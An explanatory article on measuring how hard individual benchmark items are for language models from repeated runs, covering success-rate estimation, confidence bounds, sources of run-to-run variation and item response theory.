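# Estimating the Difficulty of Benchmark Questions from Repeated Model Runs

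## What it means for a question to be hard for a model

Researchers measure what a language model can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The usual result is one number, the percentage correct. A model that gets a question right on one attempt will often get the same question wrong on the next. If researchers run every question many times and count the successes, they get a score for each question, ranging from never solved to always solved. The spread of these scores across the benchmark is its difficulty distribution. It helps researchers compare benchmarks and find faulty questions, and it gives some evidence about why models fail.

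### Benchmarks, items and graders

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. The entries in the dataset are called items, a term from psychometrics, the science of testing people. An item can be anything from a multiple-choice chemistry question to a bug that the model has to fix in a software project.

Most items come with a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers hold to be correct. A grader, usually a short program, compares the model's output with the reference and marks it correct or incorrect. Programming tasks rarely have a single right answer, so the grader runs tests instead. SWE-bench Verified, for example, uses problems that users reported in popular Python projects, and a repair counts as correct only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others (Anthropic, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*).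 For open-ended answers, the grader is often a second language model with a marking scheme. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators check a model grader's verdicts against human judgments on a representative sample.

"Incorrect" means only that the grader rejected the output. Anthropic describes a flight-booking item on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed by the item's criteria, although it had found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better result for the simulated customer.

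A run is one attempt at one item. Papers also call it a trial, sample, generation, draw or rollout. Two runs on the same item can differ because language models generate text by random sampling. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. A different token early in the reasoning can lead the model to use a different method and sometimes reach a different answer.

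At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, a procedure called greedy decoding. In principle the output should be the same on every run, but in practice it still varies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points to causes outside the sampling step, such as the way a provider batches many users' requests.

The differences between runs are large enough to change a benchmark score. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) ran four open models 50 times at a temperature of 0.7 on every item of four benchmarks, including MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning problems. When they scored each model on one run per item, as leaderboards commonly do, the gap between its best and worst MuSR scores was 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

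### The proportion-correct index

People who write tests for people have long needed to know which questions are hard. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, credit Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who built the first intelligence test, with the idea of plotting performance against children's age as a help in test design. The oldest index of item difficulty is simpler still, and it belongs to what psychometricians now call classical test theory. If N people attempt an item and X of them answer correctly, the index is

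P = X / N.

P is customarily called the "difficulty index", although a higher P means an easier item. *From Model to Classroom* (2025), a study of machine-written exam questions, reports 1 − P for that reason. P is still in common use. *Assessing Student Ability to Select an Algorithmic Paradigm* (2026), which evaluates a test for computing students, treats P values from 0.2 to 0.8 as ideal, because a question that nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails does little to distinguish between students.

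In that formula, N is the number of people, each of whom answers once. A teacher cannot ask one student the same question fifty times and treat the results as fifty fresh attempts, because the student remembers. The teacher therefore cannot measure a particular student's chance of answering the question correctly, so the index describes the group instead.

A researcher can give a language model the same question fifty times, because a run in a new session carries nothing over from the one before. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore treats repeated responses as independent draws from one distribution, once the model, the item and the test procedure are fixed. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this assumption in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough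 numerical estimate, about 350 answers per model and question. From each answer's error they subtracted the model's average error on that question in the same batch of runs, then checked whether the remainders of different answers were correlated. The correlations were close to zero, between −0.010 and +0.032, as independent sampling predicts. The models were small or mid-sized and the answers were numbers, so the result does not cover every kind of benchmark.

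Researchers have few models relative to the number of questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on evaluation results, lists 48 models and 12,257 questions for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 14 systems and 812 tasks for WebArena, a test of web navigation. MMLU-Pro therefore has about 250 questions per model, a ratio that is rare in school examinations. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) add in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that models' abilities on a benchmark may be skewed or clustered, which the standard tools for human tests were not built to handle.

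Different models' errors are also correlated. When Fortuna and Bertalanič took one answer per question from each of two different models, the errors correlated at 0.591 across the questions, compared with 0.906 for two answers from the same model. The 0.906 is consistent with the near-zero correlations above because two runs share the model's average error on each question, and only chance remains once that average is removed. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models can look correlated simply because all of them pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones, which explains some of the similarity between models. Similar training text and mistakes in the answer key may also contribute. Whatever the causes, a dozen models are a poor substitute for a dozen students picked at random from a large population. A proportion correct over those models describes only that dozen and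 may change when another model is added.

### Success rate, difficulty, pass@k and pass^k

The basic quantity for a single model is the success rate, p, which is the probability that the model answers a given item correctly on one run under fixed settings. Zhang and colleagues call it P(correct) and define it for a model together with its sampling settings, so the same model has a separate p at each temperature. Researchers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it as the fraction of runs that are correct. The error in this estimate shrinks as the number of runs grows.

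An item's difficulty for one model is then 1 − p. For a panel (a stated set of models), the simplest counterpart is the average failure rate. But the same panel average of 50% can come from ten models that each succeed on half their runs, or from five that always succeed and five that never do. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are. They instead use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each tested model's ability and each item's difficulty together.

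Two more measures describe what happens over several runs. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs is correct. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k are. If the runs are independent, both follow from p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model succeeds on an item 75% of the time, the rate in Anthropic's illustration, the chance that all three of three runs succeed (pass^3) is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is about 98%. Pass@k is the relevant figure for a programmer who can test each proposed repair and needs only one that works, while pass^k is more relevant to a company whose customers each get a single reply and expect it to be right.

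For a whole benchmark, researchers compute pass@k and pass^k for each item and then average, because benchmarks with the same average accuracy can differ on both measures. Suppose a model scores 50% on two benchmarks. On the first, it always solves half the items and never solves the rest. On the second, it has a 50% chance of solving each item on any run. With ten runs per item, pass@10 and pass^10 are both 50% on the first benchmark, while on the second pass@10 rises to 99.9% and pass^10 falls to 0.1%. Anthropic's remark that pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0% by ten trials therefore applies only to intermittent items, which the same model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

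### Hard for which model, under which settings

A question's difficulty may depend on who or what is answering it. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, each labelled for difficulty by its writer. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, finds that these labels are only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 leading models. NIST suggests that people and models may struggle with different things, or that the writers may have misjudged the difficulty for people as well. Research on school tests gives some support to the first explanation. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compares models' answers with pupils' results and finds that the models do not reproduce the human pattern to a sufficient degree, even when the researchers use smaller models or change the temperature.

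A question's difficulty depends on the settings as much as on the choice of model. On MuSR, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and 29.0% over the 50 sampled runs of Zhang and colleagues, so a greedy answer can't replace repeated sampling as a measure of the success rate. The wording of the prompt, the amount of reasoning the evaluator allows, and the provider that hosts the model can also change p. When the model is an agent, meaning it works through a task in many steps with tools, the benchmark also tests its scaffold, the surrounding program that gives it tools and feeds back results. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that an ability estimate for such a pair partly reflects the scaffold. Hardware also affects agents' scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between its most and least generous allocations of computing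 resources.

Runs under different settings should not be pooled, because a success rate that mixes two prompts is an average of two success rates, weighted by the number of runs each prompt happened to get. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, some models had received two versions of the prompt. When the researchers ignored this and measured each error against the question's overall average, answers from the same batch correlated at up to 0.65, although the correct figure was close to zero.

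### Six items, ten runs each

Suppose a model attempts each of six items ten times under the same settings and gets 10, 10, 9, 5, 1 and 0 correct. Its estimated success rates are 100%, 100%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 0%, and its score is 58.3%, or 35 correct runs out of 60. There are at least four defensible ways to calculate what share of the benchmark it fails.

| What counts as a failure | Count | Share | Question it answers |
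|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong run | 25 of 60 runs | 41.7% | How often does a single attempt go wrong? |
| An item with no correct run | 1 of 6 items | 16.7% | What did ten attempts fail to reach? |
| An item with most of its runs wrong | 2 of 6 items | 33.3% | Where is the model usually wrong? |
| An item with at least one wrong run | 4 of 6 items | 66.7% | Where did the model fail to succeed every time? |

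The first figure is the complement of the ordinary score. The second is the failure rate for a user who can recognise a correct answer among ten. The model solved five of the six items at least once, so its observed pass@10 is 83.3%. The third is close to the error rate of a majority vote over the ten runs, but the two can differ. If the wrong answers to an item are scattered, a correct answer that appears in only four of the ten runs can still be the most common one. The last is the complement of the observed pass^10, the share of items the model answered correctly in all ten runs, which was two of the six.

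Three of these figures also depend on the number of runs per item; the exception is the share of wrong runs, whose expected value stays the same. With one run per item, the four definitions give the same figure, because the model has failed either all of an item's runs or none of them. Further runs can only lower the count of never-solved items and raise the count of items with at least one failure. The sorting of items can also change by chance. If the true success rate on the third item is 90%, ten new runs would all be correct about 35% of the time, and the item would then look as safe as the first two. A claim that a model "fails 20% of a benchmark" should therefore come with both the definition used and the number of runs.

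Real benchmarks show the same ambiguity. NIST compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of questions about small tables of data, and the other requires judging whether a logical argument is valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on the table questions, and those questions varied more in difficulty, so the failures were concentrated on particular questions. More of the failures on the logic task were intermittent, so further attempts would produce more new correct answers there. Some of those could be lucky guesses, though, because a random choice between "valid" and "invalid" is right half the time.

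## Estimating one model's success rate on one question

If a model answers a question correctly in 7 of 10 runs, the natural estimate of its success rate is 70%. But a model with a true rate of 50% would give at least 7 correct answers about one time in six. The likely size of the error depends on the number of runs and on whether they all repeat the same experiment.

### Two levels of chance

Zhang and colleagues treat a benchmark result as the outcome of two random steps. First, each item gets a success rate from a distribution that covers the whole benchmark. Then each run on that item is a coin toss that comes up "correct" at that rate. For n items and k runs per item, they write

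p_i ~ P(μ, σ) for items i = 1, …, n

y_ij ~ Bernoulli(p_i) for runs j = 1, …, k

Here μ is the mean success rate over all the items the benchmark might have contained, and σ is the standard deviation of those rates. The result y_ij is 1 if run j on item i is correct and 0 otherwise. "Bernoulli" is the statistical name for one toss of a possibly biased coin.

The estimate of p_i is the item's correct runs divided by k, and the benchmark score is the average of these estimates. An item's estimate has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the true value) of

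√(p(1 − p)/k).

The error is largest when the true rate is 50%, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

The error of the benchmark score has two parts. The first is the luck of the individual runs. For one item, the variance (the square of the standard error) of the average of k runs is p(1 − p)/k. The mean of p² over the items is μ² + σ², so p(1 − p) averages μ − μ² − σ². The second part is the luck of which items ended up in the benchmark, and its variance per item is σ². By the law of total variance the two parts add up, and averaging over n independent items divides the sum by n:

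Var(score) = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

More runs shrink only the first term. For a benchmark with n = 500, μ = 0.6 and σ² = 0.12, the formula gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Runs per item (k) | One item with a true rate of 50% | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 15.8 | 1.62 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.56 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.55 |

Repeated runs are mainly useful for studying individual items. Going from one run to ten per item removes about two thirds of the error in the item's score but only a quarter of the error in the benchmark score. If the evaluator used the same 5,000 runs on 5,000 different items, the benchmark error would fall to 0.69 points, but each item would have only one right or wrong result.

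The variance in this example is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the Beta(μ, 1 − μ) distribution fits the spread of success rates well. Its variance is μ(1 − μ)/2, which is 0.12 when μ is 0.6.

The second term of the formula matters only to someone who wants to generalise beyond the questions in the benchmark. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explicitly treats those questions as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of similar questions. That is usually the right view, because people rarely care about 500 particular questions for their own sake. Wang gives two exceptions: a driving test with published questions, and a list of important open problems. In those cases the second term drops out, and the standard error in the example is 1.55 points with one run per question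 and 0.49 with ten.

Miller also calculates how much repeated runs reduce the variance of a benchmark score. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per item cut the variance by a third compared with one run, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares ways to spend the same budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Making every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of spending first on more items and then, once the items ran out, on alternative prompts.

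Repeated runs are more useful when comparing two models. If both models answer the same items, an evaluator can subtract one model's result from the other's on each item, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. The remaining variation is mostly run-to-run chance, which averaging reduces. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing two models' separate single-run scores can detect a difference of about 11 points, while a paired comparison of averaged runs can detect a difference of 2 to 4 points.

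All of this assumes that items are independent, and many are not. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. When Miller corrected for this on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error tripled.

### When every run fails

The usual standard error formula is unreliable when the estimated success rate is near 0 or 1. If a model fails an item eight times out of eight, the estimated rate is 0, and √(p(1 − p)/k) gives a standard error of 0, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show the same problem for whole benchmarks with few questions, and the arithmetic is identical for an item with few runs. The usual 95% interval can also extend past 100%. For 9 correct runs out of 10, it goes from 71%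 to 109%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0% and 100%, and for the same item it gives 60% to 98%.

For an item with no successes there is an exact bound. If the true success rate is p, the chance that k independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^k. Any p that makes this chance smaller than 5% is hard to reconcile with the result, so the 95% upper bound is the p at which it equals 5%:

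upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

After 6 failures the bound is 39%, after 8 it is 31%, and after 50 it is 5.8%. For more than about 30 runs, 3/k is a good approximation. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 failures in a row. By the same reasoning, an item with ten successes in ten runs could have a true success rate as low as 74%.

A few runs therefore support much weaker conclusions than they seem to. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, several models attempted an expense-reimbursement task three times each. One model scored 0.10 out of 1 on every attempt, and the paper suggests that it had a "deterministic failure mode". But three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. Another model scored 0.10 on its first two attempts and 0.70 on the third.

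The bound holds for one item at a time. If a benchmark contains 100 items that the model solves on 5% of runs, the model will fail about eight of them on all 50 of 50 runs. A list of never-solved items will usually include some that the model can occasionally solve.

### Pulling extreme estimates inward

Researchers who need a single number for each item can avoid estimates of exactly 0% or 100% by starting from a prior, a distribution that describes which success rates were plausible before the first run. The Beta distributions, which cover the range from 0 to 1, make the calculation easy. With a Beta(a, b) prior and s correct runs out of k, the updated distribution is Beta(a + s, b + k − s), and its mean is

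(a + s)/(a + b + k).

A Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect as adding a + b imaginary runs to the real ones, with a of them correct. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every success rate is equally plausible before any runs are observed, and the imaginary runs are one success and one failure.

The item with eight failures in eight runs has a raw estimate of 0%, which the uniform prior raises to 1/10, or 10%. After 50 failures in 50 runs, the estimate would be 1/52, or 1.9%, because the prior's imaginary runs count for less as real ones accumulate. For an item with eight successes in eight runs, the prior lowers the estimate from 100% to 90%, and for one with four successes in eight runs, the estimate stays at 50%.

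The choice of prior matters most when runs are few. The benchmark in the worked example has a mean of 60% and many items near 0% or 100%, which matches a Beta(0.6, 0.4) prior. With this prior, the eight failures give an estimate of 6.7%, instead of 10% with the uniform prior. The uniform prior pulls every item towards 50% on any benchmark, and with eight runs per item it would lower this benchmark's expected score from 60% to 58%. The adjusted figures are therefore safer for individual items, but the raw average is safer for the whole benchmark. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, suggest basing the prior on results from a related model, such as an older version of the one being tested.

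A uniform prior doesn't change how items rank by estimated success rate if they all have the same number of runs, but it can if the numbers differ. An item with no successes in two runs gets an estimate of 25%, and an item with one success in ten gets 17%, although the raw rates are 0% and 10%. Two runs are too few to show that the first item is hard. Its 25% comes mostly from the prior and is not evidence that the model can solve it, so a report that includes such an estimate should also give the raw counts.

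### Greedy and sampled scores

In their early-2025 experiment, Zhang and colleagues also ran each of the four open models once with greedy decoding, to compare with the 50 sampled runs per item. Besides MuSR, they used MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (instruction-following tasks that a program can grade). Each cell below gives the greedy score, the average sampled score, and the gap in points between the best and worst sampled runs.

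| Benchmark (items) | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (12,187) | 46.2 / 46.1 / 10.0 | 63.8 / 63.4 / 3.9 | 53.3 / 53.0 / 1.3 | 39.7 / 36.3 / 1.5 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 86.1 / 85.6 / 18.6 | 95.6 / 95.3 / 4.8 | 90.2 / 90.2 / 2.3 | 86.1 / 84.9 / 3.1 |
| IFEval (541) | 74.5 / 71.1 / 8.3 | 82.6 / 80.2 / 5.9 | 72.6 / 71.2 / 5.9 | 51.4 / 49.8 / 5.6 |
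| MuSR (756) | 24.8 / 29.0 / 8.2 | 56.3 / 57.9 / 5.4 | 49.2 / 50.9 / 8.3 | 49.7 / 50.8 / 8.6 |

Greedy decoding gave a higher score than sampling for all four models on IFEval and a lower score for all four on MuSR. An example from Miller shows how it can shift the score in either direction. A model answers true-or-false questions with a single token. At temperature zero it always gives its more probable answer, so it always gets an item with a 60% success rate right and an item with a 40% rate wrong. If the success rates are spread evenly between one third and 1, their average is 67%, but the greedy score is 75%. With enough items just below 50%, the greedy score would be lower than the average. This simple rule doesn't apply when the model reasons at length before answering, because choosing the most probable next word at each step may not lead to the most probable final answer.

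Some of the gaps between the best and worst run are too large for the two-level model. On the 12,187 items of MMLU-Pro, the scores of independent runs have a standard deviation of at most 0.45 points, so the best and worst of 50 runs should differ by at most about 4.5 standard deviations, or 2 points. Qwen and Ministral fit this, with gaps of 1.3 and 1.5, but Llama 3.1 8B has a gap of 10.0. On GSM8K, Llama's gap is 18.6, where chance would explain only about 6. Something must have raised or lowered the results of many items together in at least one of the Llama runs, although Zhang and colleagues present the gaps as agreeing with their formula. The cause could be a fault in the server or in the extraction of answers. The averages over 50 runs are much less sensitive to one bad run than the gaps are.

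A larger, more recent experiment on agents does fit the model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each combination of three open models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all. The standard deviation between runs of the same configuration was 0.7 to 1.8 points, close to the 1.55 that the worked example gives for a fixed set of 500 items. Single-run scores still differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points within a configuration, so an improvement of two or three points between two single runs may be chance.

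The effect of temperature in that study depended on the model. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, with the same scaffold. Devstral-2, a bigger model, scored 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at zero, a difference well within the noise.

### What differs between identical requests

Even at temperature zero, the agents' scores varied about as much as they did with sampling. This is partly due to computer arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type and number of processors and on how many requests the server handles at once. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites a finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that this dependence on the number of simultaneous requests is a primary reason why identical requests to commercial servers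 get different replies.

When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can make greedy decoding pick a different one, and everything after it can change. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% under another. They also ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model greedily on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, was 9 points in the common 16-bit format BF16 and zero in the more precise 32-bit format.

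Users of commercial models can't choose the number format and usually can't fix the random draws. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most providers don't let users set a seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Even when a provider does, using the same seed doesn't guarantee identical output.

Repeated requests capture this kind of variation if the researcher spreads them out over time. Fifty runs sent in one burst may share a machine, a version of the server software and any temporary faults. Fortuna and Bertalanič found near-zero correlations between runs, but they first subtracted each batch's average, so their result does not rule out such shared effects. Running every item once, then again on another day, makes a shift between batches visible.

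If the evaluator records refusals separately, the success rate can be calculated with or without them. Suppose ten runs give six correct answers, one wrong answer and three refusals. The success rate is 60% if a refusal counts as a failure, and 86% among the runs in which the model answered. Hariri and colleagues allow more than two outcomes, such as correct, wrong, refused and badly formatted, and give Bayesian formulas for estimating the probability of each.

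### What identical requests cannot reveal

When an evaluator sends the same prompt fifty times, the wording, the order of the answer options, the temperature, the token limit and usually the grader stay the same. The results don't show how changing these conditions would affect the success rate, and the confidence interval doesn't include that uncertainty.

A model's success on a single question can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of eight benchmarks without changing their meaning, for instance by rephrasing them or adding typing errors, extra spaces or quotation marks. They then split the variation in results into stable differences between questions and flips between correct and incorrect across versions of the same question. Flips made up roughly half of the variation for most open models, and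 more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because each version was run only once and some results would have flipped even if the wording had stayed the same. Typing errors and similar damage lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.4 points when it reasoned step by step and by 2.8 points when it did not, so reasoning helped only a little.

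Messing found a much smaller effect on MMLU, where four prompt variants scored between 83.9% and 85.3% and wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. The two findings are compatible, partly because Messing's variants were milder and did not deliberately damage the text. A new wording also makes some items easier and others harder, and these changes largely cancel in an average over hundreds of items but not in the score of a single item. A score from one prompt therefore generalizes less well to other wordings for a single item than for a whole benchmark. An evaluator with 50 runs per item could use ten wordings five times each and report the spread of the ten success rates as well as their average.

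The order of the options has a similar effect in multiple-choice tests. A model that favours option A will look reliable on a question whose answer is A, however often it runs. Messing cites a 2024 study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which small changes to the order moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard. Shuffling the options between runs exposes the bias. The answer format also affects scores. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) scored Llama 3 70B at 78.7% on MMLU when it chose between lettered options. Its score was 60.6% when they hid the list of options and checked which answer text the model gave the highest probability.

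Evaluators can vary temperature, but they cannot always hold it equal across models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, saw accuracy change by up to 15 points between temperatures on small mathematics benchmarks, and they advise choosing the best temperature for each model. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model, but OpenAI's reasoning models accept only their default of 1.0. When temperatures differ in this way, each success rate describes a model at its own setting.

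A token limit can make a model fail a question by cutting off its reply. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lowering the limit reduced scores, especially on long problems, and that replies close to their limit of 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. Harder items tend to need longer reasoning, so a tight limit makes them look harder than they are. Cut-off replies and wrong answers both score zero, but the evaluator can tell them apart by recording why each reply ended. Only a run with a higher limit shows whether the model would have reached the answer. Restricting the amount of reasoning can also lower the success rate. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so their figures are weak evidence of how the model performs at full effort.

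A grader's mistakes do not average out either. If the grader rejects a share f of correct answers and accepts a share g of wrong ones, the observed success rate settles at

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

instead of p. With g at 2%, an item that the model never solves will show one success in 50 runs on average. An exact-match grader that expects "0.5" will reject "1/2" every time, and the item will look impossible. For this reason Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend graders that recognise equivalent expressions.

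When the grader is itself a language model, the choice of grader can matter more than anything else. Messing had three models judge whether 141 chatbot replies to risky prompts were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 17%. Variation between identical calls contributed less than 0.5%. Compared with one call per reply, using three judges and three prompts without repeats took nine calls and cut the standard error by 49%. Using the three judges with five prompts and eight repeats each took 120 calls and lowered the error by only another 5%.

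## Combining runs from several models into one difficulty score

The simplest difficulty score for a panel of models is its average failure rate on the item:

D = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M)/M

Here p₁ to p_M are the success rates of the M models on the item. Each model counts equally, however many runs it has. If the evaluator pooled all the runs instead, a model with 100 runs would count ten times as much as a model with 10.

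Many papers use item response theory (IRT) instead, often on the grounds that an average ignores which models failed. The reasoning is that an item the best models fail must be harder than one that only the worst models fail, but only some versions of IRT make this distinction.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model. It gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and it sets the probability of a correct answer to

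P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two units higher. The probability depends only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Researchers often set it at the panel's average ability.

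The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

A third parameter, c, is a floor for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives an intuitive reading of this formula. The test-taker either knows the answer, with the probability that σ gives, or makes a guess that has probability c of being right. On a question with four options, c is about 25%, so a model with a 40% chance of knowing the answer gets it right 55% of the time. Some researchers add a fourth parameter, a ceiling below 100%, which is mainly useful for finding label errors.

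To fit any of these models, a program looks for the parameter values that make the observed results most probable. Neither the abilities nor the difficulties are known at the start, so the program can estimate them in turn. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) describe a program that starts from rough values based on each model's and each item's share of correct answers. It then adjusts the abilities with the items fixed, adjusts the items with the abilities fixed, resets the zero point and unit of the scale, and repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. When discrimination varies, the formula multiplies two unknowns, a and θ, so the program may stop at a solution that is not the best one.

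The difficulty of an item that every model failed has no finite best estimate, because a higher b always fits the failures slightly better. Programs handle this by adding a prior, as in the single-model estimates, or by capping the difficulty.

### Does it matter which models failed?

In the one-parameter model it does not, provided that every model attempts every item equally often. The reason is visible in the formula for the probability of the whole response matrix. Let x_ij be 1 if model i solves item j and 0 if it fails. The probability of all the results together is the product, over every model and item, of

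e^(x_ij(θ_i − b_j)) / (1 + e^(θ_i − b_j)).

The denominators contain no results. When the numerators are multiplied out, they become

e^(Σ r_i θ_i − Σ s_j b_j),

where r_i is the number of items that model i solved and s_j is the number of models that solved item j. The results therefore enter the calculation only as totals. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic, because the rest of the data adds nothing to the estimate once the total is known.

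The best-fitting difficulty of item j is the value at which the predicted number of solvers equals the actual number:

σ(θ₁ − b_j) + σ(θ₂ − b_j) + … + σ(θ_M − b_j) = s_j

The abilities on the left are the same for every item, and the sum falls as b_j rises, so an item solved by fewer models gets a higher difficulty, and items solved by equally many models get the same difficulty. Ranking the items by average failure rate therefore gives the same order. The argument also holds for ten runs per model, with s_j as the total number of correct runs, and for any prior that treats all items alike.

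A strong model has an ability of 1, and a weak model has an ability of −1. Only the strong model solves item A, and only the weak model solves item B. Each item has one solver out of two, so both get a difficulty of 0. At that difficulty, the chance that only the weak model succeeds is 7%, against 53% for only the strong model. The ratio between these two probabilities is e², or about 7.4, whatever the item's difficulty, so knowing which model succeeded adds no information about how hard the item is. Item B's unlikely result is still a reason to doubt that the statistical model fits the item, perhaps because its reference answer is wrong.

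The same algebra applies to the models' scores. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, simulated five models answering 100 questions. Two models solved 85 each, on slightly different sets of questions, and two others solved 61 each. The one-parameter fit gave both models in each pair the same ability, just as plain accuracy gave them the same score.

When every model has answered every question, a one-parameter IRT model ranks the questions in the same order as their average accuracy. This limits a common argument for IRT, made in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), that average accuracy typically covers one question at a time, whereas IRT fits questions and models jointly. Kordi and colleagues fitted a one-parameter model to results from more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets, then sorted each dataset's questions into ten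 equal bins by difficulty. If every model answered all the questions in a dataset, plain failure rates would have produced almost the same bins.

*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) fits the one-parameter (Rasch) model to results from up to 5,000 AI models and describes the resulting difficulty measurement as "invariant and noise-aware". If the Rasch formula were exactly right, any panel of AI models would give the same difficulties, apart from a shift in the zero point and sampling error. It is an assumption that real AI models follow the formula. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) objects to IRT because its estimates depend on the population of test-takers.

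The one-parameter model ranks items in the same order as their failure rates but changes the spacing between them. On a panel of equally able models, a rise in the failure rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 units of difficulty, while a rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.4. A histogram of fitted difficulties will therefore have longer tails than a histogram of failure rates, and a regression on difficulty will give more influence to the extreme items.

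### Where averages and fitted difficulties part

Average failure rates are not comparable when different models attempted different items. Suppose ten strong models, with abilities of 1.5, attempt item X, and ten weak models, with abilities of −0.5, attempt item Y. Six models solve each item, so both have a failure rate of 40%. The one-parameter model gives X a difficulty of 1.1 and Y a difficulty of −0.9, and it predicts that a model with an ability of 0.5 would solve X 36% of the time and Y 80% of the time. This works only if both groups also attempted some of the same items, because those shared items put their abilities on one scale.

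*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compares the two methods on sparse, unevenly missing results and finds that IRT recovers the true order but averaging does not. Most of its datasets were simulated from a two-parameter model, so the IRT program used the same formula that generated the data. The simulations show how much missing results can distort an average, but not how well IRT would correct the distortion on a real benchmark.

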